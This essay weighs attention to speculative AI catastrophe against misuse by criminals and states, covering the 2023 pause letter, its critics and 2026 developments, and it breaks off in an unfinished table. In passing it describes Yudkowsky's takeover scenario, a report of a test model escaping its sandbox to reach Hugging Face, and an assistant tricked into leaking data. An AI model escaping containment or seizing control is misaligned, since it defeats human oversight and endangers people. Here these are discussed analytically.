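# Speculative AI catastrophe and misuse by existing bad actors: which gets attention, and why

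## What is being compared, and how the dispute began

Since 2023, researchers, company leaders and politicians have argued in public over which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) deserve attention. Some warn that future AI systems could kill everyone or escape human control. Critics say these warnings distract from the damage AI already does. Still others would focus first on people who use AI to do harm, such as fraudsters, terrorists, hostile governments and abusers. Much of the argument rests on the premise that stories of catastrophe get more attention, which is a factual claim that could be wrong.

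### Three kinds of danger

The debate usually has two sides, but at least three different things are under discussion.

A catastrophic scenario describes how AI could cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control, either through people's use of it or through its own actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for two decades, sketched one in TIME in March 2023. In it, a system far more intelligent than people starts out confined to computers. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, then uses the products to build artificial life forms that give it a foothold in the physical world. Everyone dies soon afterwards. This scenario involves loss of control, in which AI systems pursue ends that no one intended and people cannot stop them. It is also an example of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of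 humanity's prospects. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, also count a permanent dystopia as existential, since humanity would never recover from it.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to harm others. It is carried out by a threat actor, which is an identifiable person, group or state with the intent and some capability to do harm. For example, a criminal might use AI to clone a boss's voice, then phone an employee and ask for company money to be sent to an unfamiliar account. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, lists this kind of impersonation, along with propaganda and pornography, as the main harmful uses of deepfakes, which are images, video or audio fabricated or altered with AI.

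Structural harm can occur without an attacker. For example, face-recognition software produces more false matches for Black faces than for others, and police officers who trust a false match arrest the wrong man. Biased hiring software and job losses are other examples. Someone can still be responsible for these harms. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) insist that the companies that build AI systems are accountable for what those systems do.

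A single event can be both a catastrophe and a case of misuse, because catastrophe refers to the scale of the harm and misuse to the intent behind it. On 20 March 1995 five members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released a poison on the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died and thousands needed treatment. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the cult wanted to bring about the end of the world. If a group with the same aim used an AI model to design a contagious pathogen and learn how to make it, that would clearly be misuse by a threat actor, and it could also kill millions of people.

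Hendrycks and colleagues treat malicious use as one of four sources of catastrophic risk. The other three are races that push companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems, accidents inside the organisations that build AI, and "rogue AIs" that people fail to control. Only rogue AIs require a machine with its own aims. Most misuse is far smaller in scale, such as a scammer using a cloned voice to empty one bank account. Yudkowsky's scenario doesn't require a malicious person, since well-meaning engineers could set it off.

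### The spring of 2023

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 27 March, the European Union's police agency, Europol, warned that criminals could use such chatbots for phishing, disinformation and cybercrime, and spoke of a "grim outlook", according to Reuters' *Europol sounds alarm about criminal use of ChatGPT, sees grim outlook* (2023). The Hawaii Department of Law Enforcement's *The Criminal Use of ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the warning came out of workshops where Europol specialists had explored how criminals might abuse the technology.

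A day later, the Future of Life Institute published a much more prominent document, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked four questions. The first was about machines that "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", the second was about the automation of jobs, and the last two were about nonhuman minds that might replace us and the loss of control of civilization.

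Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article published by TIME on 29 March, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted states to be willing to bomb a data centre used to break the ban. He wrote that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

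On 1 May, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He worried about jobs and about whether people could control machines that improve themselves, but Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported that his regret was mainly about misuse. Hinton found it hard to see how anyone could "prevent the bad actors from using it for bad things", and he feared a flood of fake content that would leave ordinary people unable to tell what is true.

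On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" and asked governments to confront the threat to human existence as well.

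All of these warnings except Yudkowsky's article mentioned misuse. The organisers of the May statement still headlined their press release with extinction and nuclear war, and their critics focused on extinction.

### The reaction

Gebru and colleagues answered the pause letter within days. The letter had cited their 2021 paper on language models as evidence of AI's dangers, and they did not want to be associated with it. They accused its signatories of ignoring three harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces old forms of oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

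Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University responded to the letter in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a post in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They paired the fear in each of the letter's questions with a version of the problem that they considered real. They contrasted machine-made propaganda with careless reliance on AI, citing the news site CNET, which had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. They contrasted the end of all jobs with the shift of power from workers to companies, and mentioned people who had filtered toxic text for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour. They contrasted extinction with security flaws in existing products, such as a personal assistant that a hacker could trick into revealing its owner's data.

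Narayanan and Kapoor called the risks in the letter "speculative, futuristic". A danger is futuristic if it has not happened yet, and speculative if there is little reason to expect it. Next year's phishing emails are in the future, but nobody doubts they will arrive. A claim that some government is already swinging elections with chatbots is about the present, but may have little evidence behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor relied on this difference when they classed malicious disinformation campaigns as a speculative harm even though the tools already existed. They thought the hard part of propaganda was spreading it, and they had seen no prominent campaign that used language models.

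The usual labels add to the confusion. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to calling bias and discrimination "near term", because they will be around for the foreseeable future, and to calling failures of control "long term", because they may do significant harm within a decade. They trace the dispute partly to a disagreement about probability, in which one side thinks uncontrollable AI will eventually be possible and the other thinks the chance is negligible. That seems right for most participants, but some critics did argue from timing. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which appeared the day after the extinction statement, argues that because runaway AI depends on a scientific advance nobody can foresee, harms that people can reduce today should come first.

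In May, Oxford Internet Institute professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) also replied to Hinton, asking readers to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". Further replies that summer included Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* and Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*.

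Most of these critics contrasted extinction with bias, labour and corporate power. Criminals and hostile states seldom came up as a separate subject. The same gap appears in two stereotypes that Bristow and colleagues describe and criticise. The stereotypical "Ethics" camp cares about inequality, unfairness, mistreated workers and the environment, while the stereotypical "Alignment" camp cares about a powerful AI whose goals do not match ours. Voice cloning by a criminal gang fits neither set of concerns, and Bristow and colleagues list AI security professionals among the groups that the two-camp picture leaves out.

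The critics did mention misuse, but in scattered references, usually as one item in a list of harms the technology industry had done to people. The example of a hacked assistant implies a hacker, and *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* contains a warning about power-hungry governments. Scientific American's list includes deepfake pornography, and Gebru and colleagues mention women being forced to wear particular clothing.

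Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the pause letter, made criminal misuse the main subject. As the letter was coming out, he discussed Europol's report in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* and urged people to "think a lot more about what criminals, including terrorists, might do" with language models. He thought such misuse could itself lead to catastrophe. Terrorists with these tools, he wrote, might help to bring on a nuclear war or spread pathogens worse than covid-19. By June he was telling the news agency AFP that extinction did not much concern him for the time being because the scenarios were "not that concrete" (Jammot, 2023, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*).

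Others moved in the same direction. *AI Risks*, published in October 2023 on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, describes several factions rather than two, including people alarmed by what chatbots and deepfake generators were already doing. Princeton University's *Public Writing* page lists a 2024 Wired essay by Narayanan and Kapoor titled "Worry About Misuse of AI, Not Superintelligence". "Misuse" is ambiguous here, because in everyday speech it also covers the careless reliance that had worried them in 2023.

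### Four meanings of attention

Complaints about distraction are complaints about attention, and people use that word for at least four things. The first is the number of articles or broadcast minutes a danger receives. The second is public salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how important people think it is. The third is the time officials spend on hearings, summits and drafting laws. The fourth is money for research grants, company safety budgets and fraud investigators' pay.

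These can change independently. Newspapers may lead with extinction for a week while a police force's fraud budget, which a government set months earlier, stays the same. A single measure can also mislead. The Center for AI Safety's press release included a poll in which 61 percent of Americans agreed that AI threatens humanity's future. The poll measured how people answer when asked about the threat, not how often they otherwise think about it or whether they would rank it above fraud.

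Participants in the dispute often use "attention" to mean different things. AI Snake Oil said science-fiction worries had "sucked up the oxygen and diverted resources", which is a claim about both public conversation and money. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) observed that existential risk was being discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street, which concerns officials' time. The distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to AI catastrophe reduces attention to the harm AI does now, could be true of one kind of attention and false of another.

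### Three positions

Three positions emerged in 2023, and later writers have mostly built on them. The first is that talk of catastrophe takes attention from harm that is already happening and that governments could reduce now. The second is that catastrophe deserves attention before it happens, because a society that waits for proof may act too late. The third is that debate should start with the people who would do harm, their aims, what they can already do and what AI adds to their abilities.

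A person can hold more than one of these positions. Marcus called the choice between present and future dangers a false one, and Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that people can discuss doomsday and present harms together. The positions differ on questions of fact, some of which researchers have since tried to measure. Do the news and the public dwell on catastrophe more than on misuse? If vivid scenarios do hold attention, why? Does concern about one danger reduce or increase concern about the other? How much harm do criminals and states do with AI, and how much of that is uplift, the increase in an actor's chance of success or scale of harm over what the actor could manage without AI? Would lawmakers choose different rules if they began by specifying who the attacker is?

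## The case that talk of catastrophe distracts from misuse

In 2023, few of the critics who called extinction talk a distraction were thinking mainly of criminals. By autumn 2026, others were making much the same argument on behalf of people harmed when fraudsters, abusers and governments use AI.

### The arguments of 2023

Nature's editorial gave two reasons for dropping talk of doomsday. The first was that if governments come to see AI as all-powerful, they will race one another to control it, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It noted that a race to build AI weapons had already begun and could end in a more familiar kind of catastrophe. The second reason concerned who gets heard. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute in New York, told Nature that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts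 as an expert in this conversation".

In Scientific American, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender treated the warnings as a tactic. They thought the voluntary promises AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023 were toothless and aimed at theoretical dangers. They accused corporate laboratories of publishing bad science that drew regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. Meanwhile, they wrote, AI was already contributing to wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by the software that manages workers. Apart from deepfake pornography, most of the harms they listed are structural.

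Their case rested partly on a low opinion of the technology. They compared chatbots to Magic 8 Balls, toys that answer questions at random, and denied that language models could reason. That claim has not held up. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but random answers could not have produced it, so anyone who makes the distraction argument now has to apply it to powerful systems.

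Blake Richards of McGill University and three co-authors made a more careful version of the argument in Noema, one that relies much less on anyone's bad faith. They thought most people who raised the alarm about extinction were sincere but had overlooked a side effect. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people copy one another in deciding what to look at. Making extinction a global priority therefore takes time and attention away from other work. Richards and his co-authors named cybersecurity, privacy, workers' livelihoods and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments among the issues that would lose out. They closed with a list of real risks, of which they thought "humans misusing AI models to manipulate other humans" was perhaps the foremost.

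They also claimed that attention to extinction may get in the way of dealing with known risks, but that "the converse is not true", because work on present harms often helps against future ones. For example, a superintelligent system might need to trick people into building power stations or launching weapons for it. Human scammers already use AI to trick people, so better defences against them would also offer some protection against such a system. By contrast, guessing at a superintelligence's tactics doesn't give regulators anything they can act on this year.

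In 2024 a group of ethicists led by the bioethicist Nancy Jecker listed AI-generated child sexual abuse among neglected harms, alongside discrimination and labour exploitation. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Jecker worried about "what's not being said and where the spotlight isn't". She pointed out that few people in the technology industry need to fear that a biased algorithm will refuse them a loan or parole.

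### The restatements of 2026

The argument came back strongly in September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces the new alarm to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and said that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, then said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade.

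The science writer Philip Ball replied within a week in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026). Ball wants urgent legislation against fraud, the generation of child abuse imagery, copyright violation and deepfakes that subvert elections. Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and mainly criticizes the media for not challenging them, saying that nobody seemed curious how Hubinger had arrived at 10 percent.

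Ball also argues that talk of machines with wills of their own can hide the people responsible, a point the 2023 critics had only touched on. A model that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly sealed environment got out and gained access to the data platform Hugging Face. Reports said that it had "gone rogue". But according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, the company's engineers had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. On that account, the company was negligent and the remedy is better security. Someone worried about loss of control could still answer that a careless company with a capable model is the combination they fear.

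Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, grants that existential risk deserves some attention but objects to a fixation on it. Grossman argues that societies have proven methods for dealing with disruptive technology, and that for anyone who opposes those methods "apocalyptic fantasies can be a useful distraction". Grossman writes that the United States military relied too heavily on AI to choose targets in Iran and bombed an elementary school, killing more than 100 children, and that chatbots have encouraged people to kill themselves. Nobody intended the harm in either case, so the essay supports the claim that present dangers are serious but offers little evidence about criminals.

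The essay by Franzen, a technology journalist, comes closest to discussing threat actors. Franzen fears "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans" and considers this a much higher risk than AI acting alone. This is because Franzen believes that an AI powerful enough to end humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have tools to fight back, including other AI systems of similar strength. Critics of the labs often distrust the technology itself, but Franzen has been an enthusiast since ChatGPT appeared. Franzen also supports cooperation between companies and between countries on AI security, so it is possible to fear human misuse without demanding that people stop discussing larger dangers.

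Gary Marcus has grown less patient with talk of catastrophe since 2023. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he says the constant focus on end-of-the-world fantasies has made things worse.

### The argument in premises

These writers differ in tone and in the harms they care about. Applied to misuse, their shared argument has three premises:

1. Catastrophic scenarios get more attention than misuse.
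2. Attention is limited, and what catastrophe gains, misuse loses.
3. A given amount of attention would do more good if people spent it on misuse, because the harm is larger or easier to reduce.

It follows that people should talk less about catastrophe and more about misuse.

Newspaper archives are a better place to start checking whether catastrophe dominates public discussion than impressions from one busy month. Franzen mentions a September 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic-aligned firm whose methods have drawn criticism, in which 64 percent of respondents thought it likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. This is weak evidence of dominance, because 80 percent in the same poll expected extensive job losses within five to ten years, and neither figure measures concern about fraud.

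People's time is limited, but that alone doesn't show that attention to catastrophe displaces attention to misuse. An hour spent on catastrophe might otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI, and interest in one AI danger might even lead people to another. Price and Connelly thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They also pointed out that some near-term threats, such as the possibility that bad actors will use language models to develop weapons of mass destruction, come to light only when people study the newest systems. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have since tested for displacement in survey experiments.

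Limited attention also can't explain why the distraction described in the Noema essay would run only one way. If attention is fixed, an hour spent on scams is an hour not spent on loss of control. The distraction could be one-sided if, as the essay claims, defences against scams help with superintelligence while defences against superintelligence do little about scams. Richards and his co-authors support this with the example of open models, which anyone can download and modify. They say restrictions on releasing these models might make sense against an uncontrollable AI but would hamper efforts to promote transparency and prevent monopolies. That conflict is real, but it doesn't support their point about misuse. People who worry about criminals often want the same restrictions, because a criminal who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards.

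The comparison of benefits in the third premise is partly empirical. It depends on how much harm criminals and states do with AI, but also on how much of that harm an extra law or investigator would prevent. Fraud could be a huge problem, and another thousand hours of official time could still achieve little because thousands of people already work on it. The same hours could do more good on a smaller, neglected danger, unless that danger is so poorly understood that nobody would know how to use them.

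The comparison also depends partly on values. Richards and his co-authors liken the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the wager outweighs every rival concern, however unlikely hell may be. They are right that this is a bad way to set priorities, but the case for worrying about extinction doesn't require an infinite loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of eight million deaths, and Hubinger's 10 percent would make it 800 million. A critic who rejects the priority those figures imply has to argue that the probability is far lower, or that a certain harm to people alive today should count for more than an uncertain one of the same expected size. The Noema authors argue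 that the probability is lower, because AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs, and people could notice the danger and intervene at many points before the economy is fully automated.

### Where the argument is incomplete

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest academic examination of the argument, which it reconstructs in two steps from newspaper articles, blogs and interviews. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, and leads companies to frame discussion around the future and politicians to legislate for it. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

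Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply, and also explains why more people began to worry. Executives are prominent in AI policy, as they are in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies became prominent by playing risks down. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google as a counterexample to the claim that companies steer discussion to the future. Its chief executive publicly called the biased and historically inaccurate output of its Gemini image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

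Their evidence on politicians bears most directly on misuse. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. He vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller models that might be just as disruptive. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with fraud and disinformation as well as bias. Both politicians acted on misuse when talk of catastrophe was supposedly most distracting.

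Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they allow for some possible trade-offs. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so critics will want to examine the reasoning closely. A list of laws can't show what would have happened without talk of extinction, since a politician who signed a deepfake bill might otherwise have signed a stronger one. Their observation that funding for AI ethics organisations continued has the same problem. All four effects also concern companies, investors and politicians, while the Noema argument requires only that people have limited time. Against that version, Swoboda and colleagues offer little beyond the remark that attention is not always zero-sum and some suggestive evidence about search trends and funding.

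Critics who say that talk of catastrophe distracts from misuse are making a claim about cause and effect. To conclude that we should talk less about catastrophe, they also have to show that what people neglect matters more than what they attend to. Few of the essays attempt that comparison. Most list present harms, call extinction science fiction and leave readers to weigh the two.

Swoboda and colleagues examine a second argument, similar to Franzen's, that AI becomes an existential danger only through human failings such as malice, carelessness or poor regulation, so a society that deals with those failings has little need to study AI takeover. They reply that one may have to study takeover to find out which failings matter most. They also warn that the argument can become empty. If every bad decision by anyone involved counts as a human failing, then all harm from technology is due to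 human failing, and the advice to prevent it is too general to act on.

### Who profits from talk of catastrophe

Many critics also question the motives of people who warn of catastrophe. Their simplest argument is that warning about a product's terrible power also advertises it. Serazio (2026) made this argument in Fortune, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Richard Seymour argued from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who say their work could end humanity are also saying that it is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. Ball thinks the warnings can have this effect whether or not anyone intends it.

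In another version of the argument, companies talk about catastrophe to influence which problems regulators address. A rule about hypothetical superintelligence costs a company nothing today, whereas a rule about biased hiring software might lose it customers. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* offers some documentary evidence. American government papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but in September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating warnings of extinction. This shows that officials began discussing a new danger, but not that they stopped discussing older ones.

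The charge with the clearest economic logic is that talk of catastrophe shuts out competitors. It dates back to the 2023 debate. The Conversation reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested at the White House that the government should license those it trusts to train AI models. Emad Mostaque, who ran the rival company Stability AI, answered that licences "are a kinda moat", meaning a defence against competition. A memo reportedly leaked from Google had just warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat.

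David Sacks, who formerly ran AI policy in the Trump White House and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, is the most powerful person to make this charge. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He preferred to discipline AI companies through product liability, which makes a company pay when its product injures someone, rather than through government approvals. He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

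On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require developers of the most advanced models to carry out risk assessments, allow outside testing and have evaluators inside their companies. Sacks called this "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the firms it is supposed to restrain. The reasoning, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, is that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. For example, a compliance bill of ten million dollars a year would barely affect a company with ten billion in revenue but would put a start-up with ten employees out of business.

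How far Sacks's objection applies depends on whom the law covers. Amodei's proposals, at least as written, are aimed at frontier companies and frontier models, not at a small firm adapting a modest model for an insurance office. The objection would be strong against a law with a low threshold, or one whose high threshold was later lowered, as safety advocates who worry about small downloadable models might well want.

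The charges also conflict. Nature's editors thought that doomsday talk weakens arguments for regulation, while Sacks thinks it is a way to get regulation. Perhaps companies want rules they can afford and hope to avoid rules that would hurt them, which would make both charges partly true. But a critic who says this has to name the rules in each group, because "the industry benefits" does not adequately explain both more regulation and less.

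### The subscribers' lawsuit

Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California on 18 September 2026. They sued on behalf of all paying subscribers nationwide. On 12 September, Amodei had published an essay urging companies to cooperate in slowing down, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs say this amounted to an illegal agreement between rivals and reduced the value of what subscribers pay for.

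The suit's account of how large companies gain differs from Sacks's. Sacks says that they want costs their small competitors cannot bear, while the subscribers who are suing say that they agreed to compete less hard with one another. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers cite as further evidence a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The employees had offered that pressure as a reason for governments to step in.

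The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, while Altman had said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs' claims concern who should control the pace of AI, and they do not support the idea that catastrophe is a marketing invention. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if society leaves safety to private agreements between profit-seeking companies.

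### What a motive can and cannot show

A person can profit from saying something true. A locksmith who warns of burglars may be right, and we can check by looking at how often burglaries happen. Price and Connelly say that decision-makers should disregard attacks on the character and motives of whoever raises an alarm, except where these bear on the credibility of the advice.

Outsiders can investigate how a model reached Hugging Face, and Mitchell's criticism shows that they can reach a different view from the company's. Hubinger's 10 percent is harder to check because it is a personal estimate. The less a claim rests on public evidence, the more reasonable it is to ask who is making it. AI companies' interests are a good reason to demand evidence from them, but a poor reason to conclude that the evidence must be false.

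The history also counts against a purely commercial explanation. Swoboda and colleagues trace the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine improves itself faster and faster, to the mathematician Irving John Good in 1965. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his own involvement to 2016, "long before Anthropic was founded". Companies did not invent the warnings to sell chatbots, though this history does not explain why they repeat them now.

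Alarm can also be bad for business. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that AI leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability" in the capital. President Trump rejected their calls for regulation and spoke of a "conspiracy". Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta in 2023, was among the best-known sceptics of AI catastrophe, though one would expect every company to raise the alarm if frightening people sold AI.

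Critics proposed a test of sincerity early on. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* argued that industry leaders who believed in an imminent danger of extinction should shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments. No leading company has done so, and Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI can be built safely. But in November 2026 Anthropic took the smaller step of postponing its next model's pretraining until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the explanation that the company wanted better security and alignment first, that no incident had prompted the decision,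 and that six weeks is "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

The six-week delay did much less to postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a far longer slowdown. In the group's model, the delay postpones these capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the forecasters think is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The forecasters rated another of the company's measures more highly. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, and they estimate that continuing to do this would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

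The delay could cost the company a lot even if it has little effect on the world, and that cost is relevant to whether the company is sincere. The evidence on the cost is mixed. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead at many points. Yet its shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Investors were reacting to several pieces of news at once, and one morning's price is weak evidence of what the delay will eventually cost. Still, the delay is stronger evidence that the warnings are more than empty words than that the company has made a sacrifice.

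### Who profits from talk of misuse

Companies can also profit from fear of criminals. A company that makes software to detect cloned voices gains when employers fear a call from a fake boss, just as an AI laboratory may gain when investors imagine superintelligence. The sellers of such products are often the people who see the most attacks, so those who know the most about the threat often have a financial interest in others fearing it.

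Misuse is also the most convenient argument against open models. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests and cut off a customer. It can do neither once the model is running on someone else's computer. That is a sound reason for concern about bioweapons or hacking, but it also favours companies that sell access to closed models over rivals that give theirs away. Mostaque's complaint about moats would apply equally to a licence that a government justified by the threat of terrorism.

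Some companies also stand to benefit from the distraction argument. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, among others, for the view that current problems deserve full attention. He was then president of global affairs at Meta, which had reason to fear rules for the largest models. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay with three others, is a vice president at Google. If their employers' interests were enough to dismiss what they say, readers would have to dismiss some of the best advocates of the distraction argument as well as Amodei and Altman.

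## The case for attending to catastrophe before it happens

Societies usually learn to handle a danger by suffering from it first. After a fraud, a bank can work out how the criminals did it and block the next attempt. That wouldn't work for human extinction, which would leave nobody to use the lesson, or for a permanent loss of control over AI, when the lesson would come too late. Anyone who wants to prevent these catastrophes has to act before one happens, on weaker evidence than people normally demand.

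### A low bar for large dangers

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas, he points out that emergency rooms already follow this rule of risk management. They treat many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack patients, because missing a real heart attack could be fatal. Criminal courts err in the other direction and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. With extinction, wrongly dismissing the danger would be far worse than worrying for nothing. Price therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to dismiss the danger, even an expert on AI.

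Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had damaged the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had predicted the problem six months earlier, and on the day before the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the agency thought it was about one in 100.

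Price concedes that the comparison with AI is loose. Thiokol's engineers had designed the part that worried them, whereas researchers who warn of extinction are mostly talking about systems that don't exist yet.

Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, roughly one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk to the species that people should accept from AI. It isn't clear what should count as a flight for AI. If each year counts as one, the limit allows an average of 800 deaths annually, or one ten-millionth of eight billion people. If a flight is the release of a powerful model, the yearly risk grows as more companies release them.

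A low bar for taking a danger seriously also doesn't settle how much attention the danger should get. A hospital that tests everyone with chest pain doesn't operate on all of them. Price's rule is a good answer to people who call extinction science fiction and want to stop discussing it, but a much weaker answer to people who think extinction deserves some attention, though less than it already gets.

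To make this case, advocates also need to show who is already working on which problems. Fraud, hacking and abuse existed long before chatbots, and police forces, banks and courts deal with them every day. A bank that has to refund defrauded customers will spend money on preventing fraud without a public campaign. An AI company has a weaker incentive to prevent extinction, because its shareholders would bear only a tiny part of the loss. In 2024 Price thought no institutions were ready to judge warnings about AI the way NASA should have judged Thiokol's. Some governments have since begun to build them, and Australia, for example, now has an AI Safety Institute. Still, the police don't always cope with existing crimes, and a woman whose former partner spreads deepfake pornography of her may find that nobody investigates.

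### Working out the expected loss

Let H be the harm that criminals and other threat actors are certain to do with AI each year, L the loss from a catastrophe, and p the probability of that catastrophe in any one year. The expected yearly loss from the catastrophe is p × L, which equals H at the break-even probability, p = H/L.

Suppose H is $80 billion, a round figure chosen for the arithmetic, and the catastrophe kills all eight billion people. Valuing each life at $1 million, to compare deaths with money, makes L $8,000 trillion. The break-even probability is then $80 billion divided by $8,000 trillion, or one in 100,000 a year.

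| Yearly probability of catastrophe | Expected yearly loss | Compared with the certain harm |
|---|---|---|
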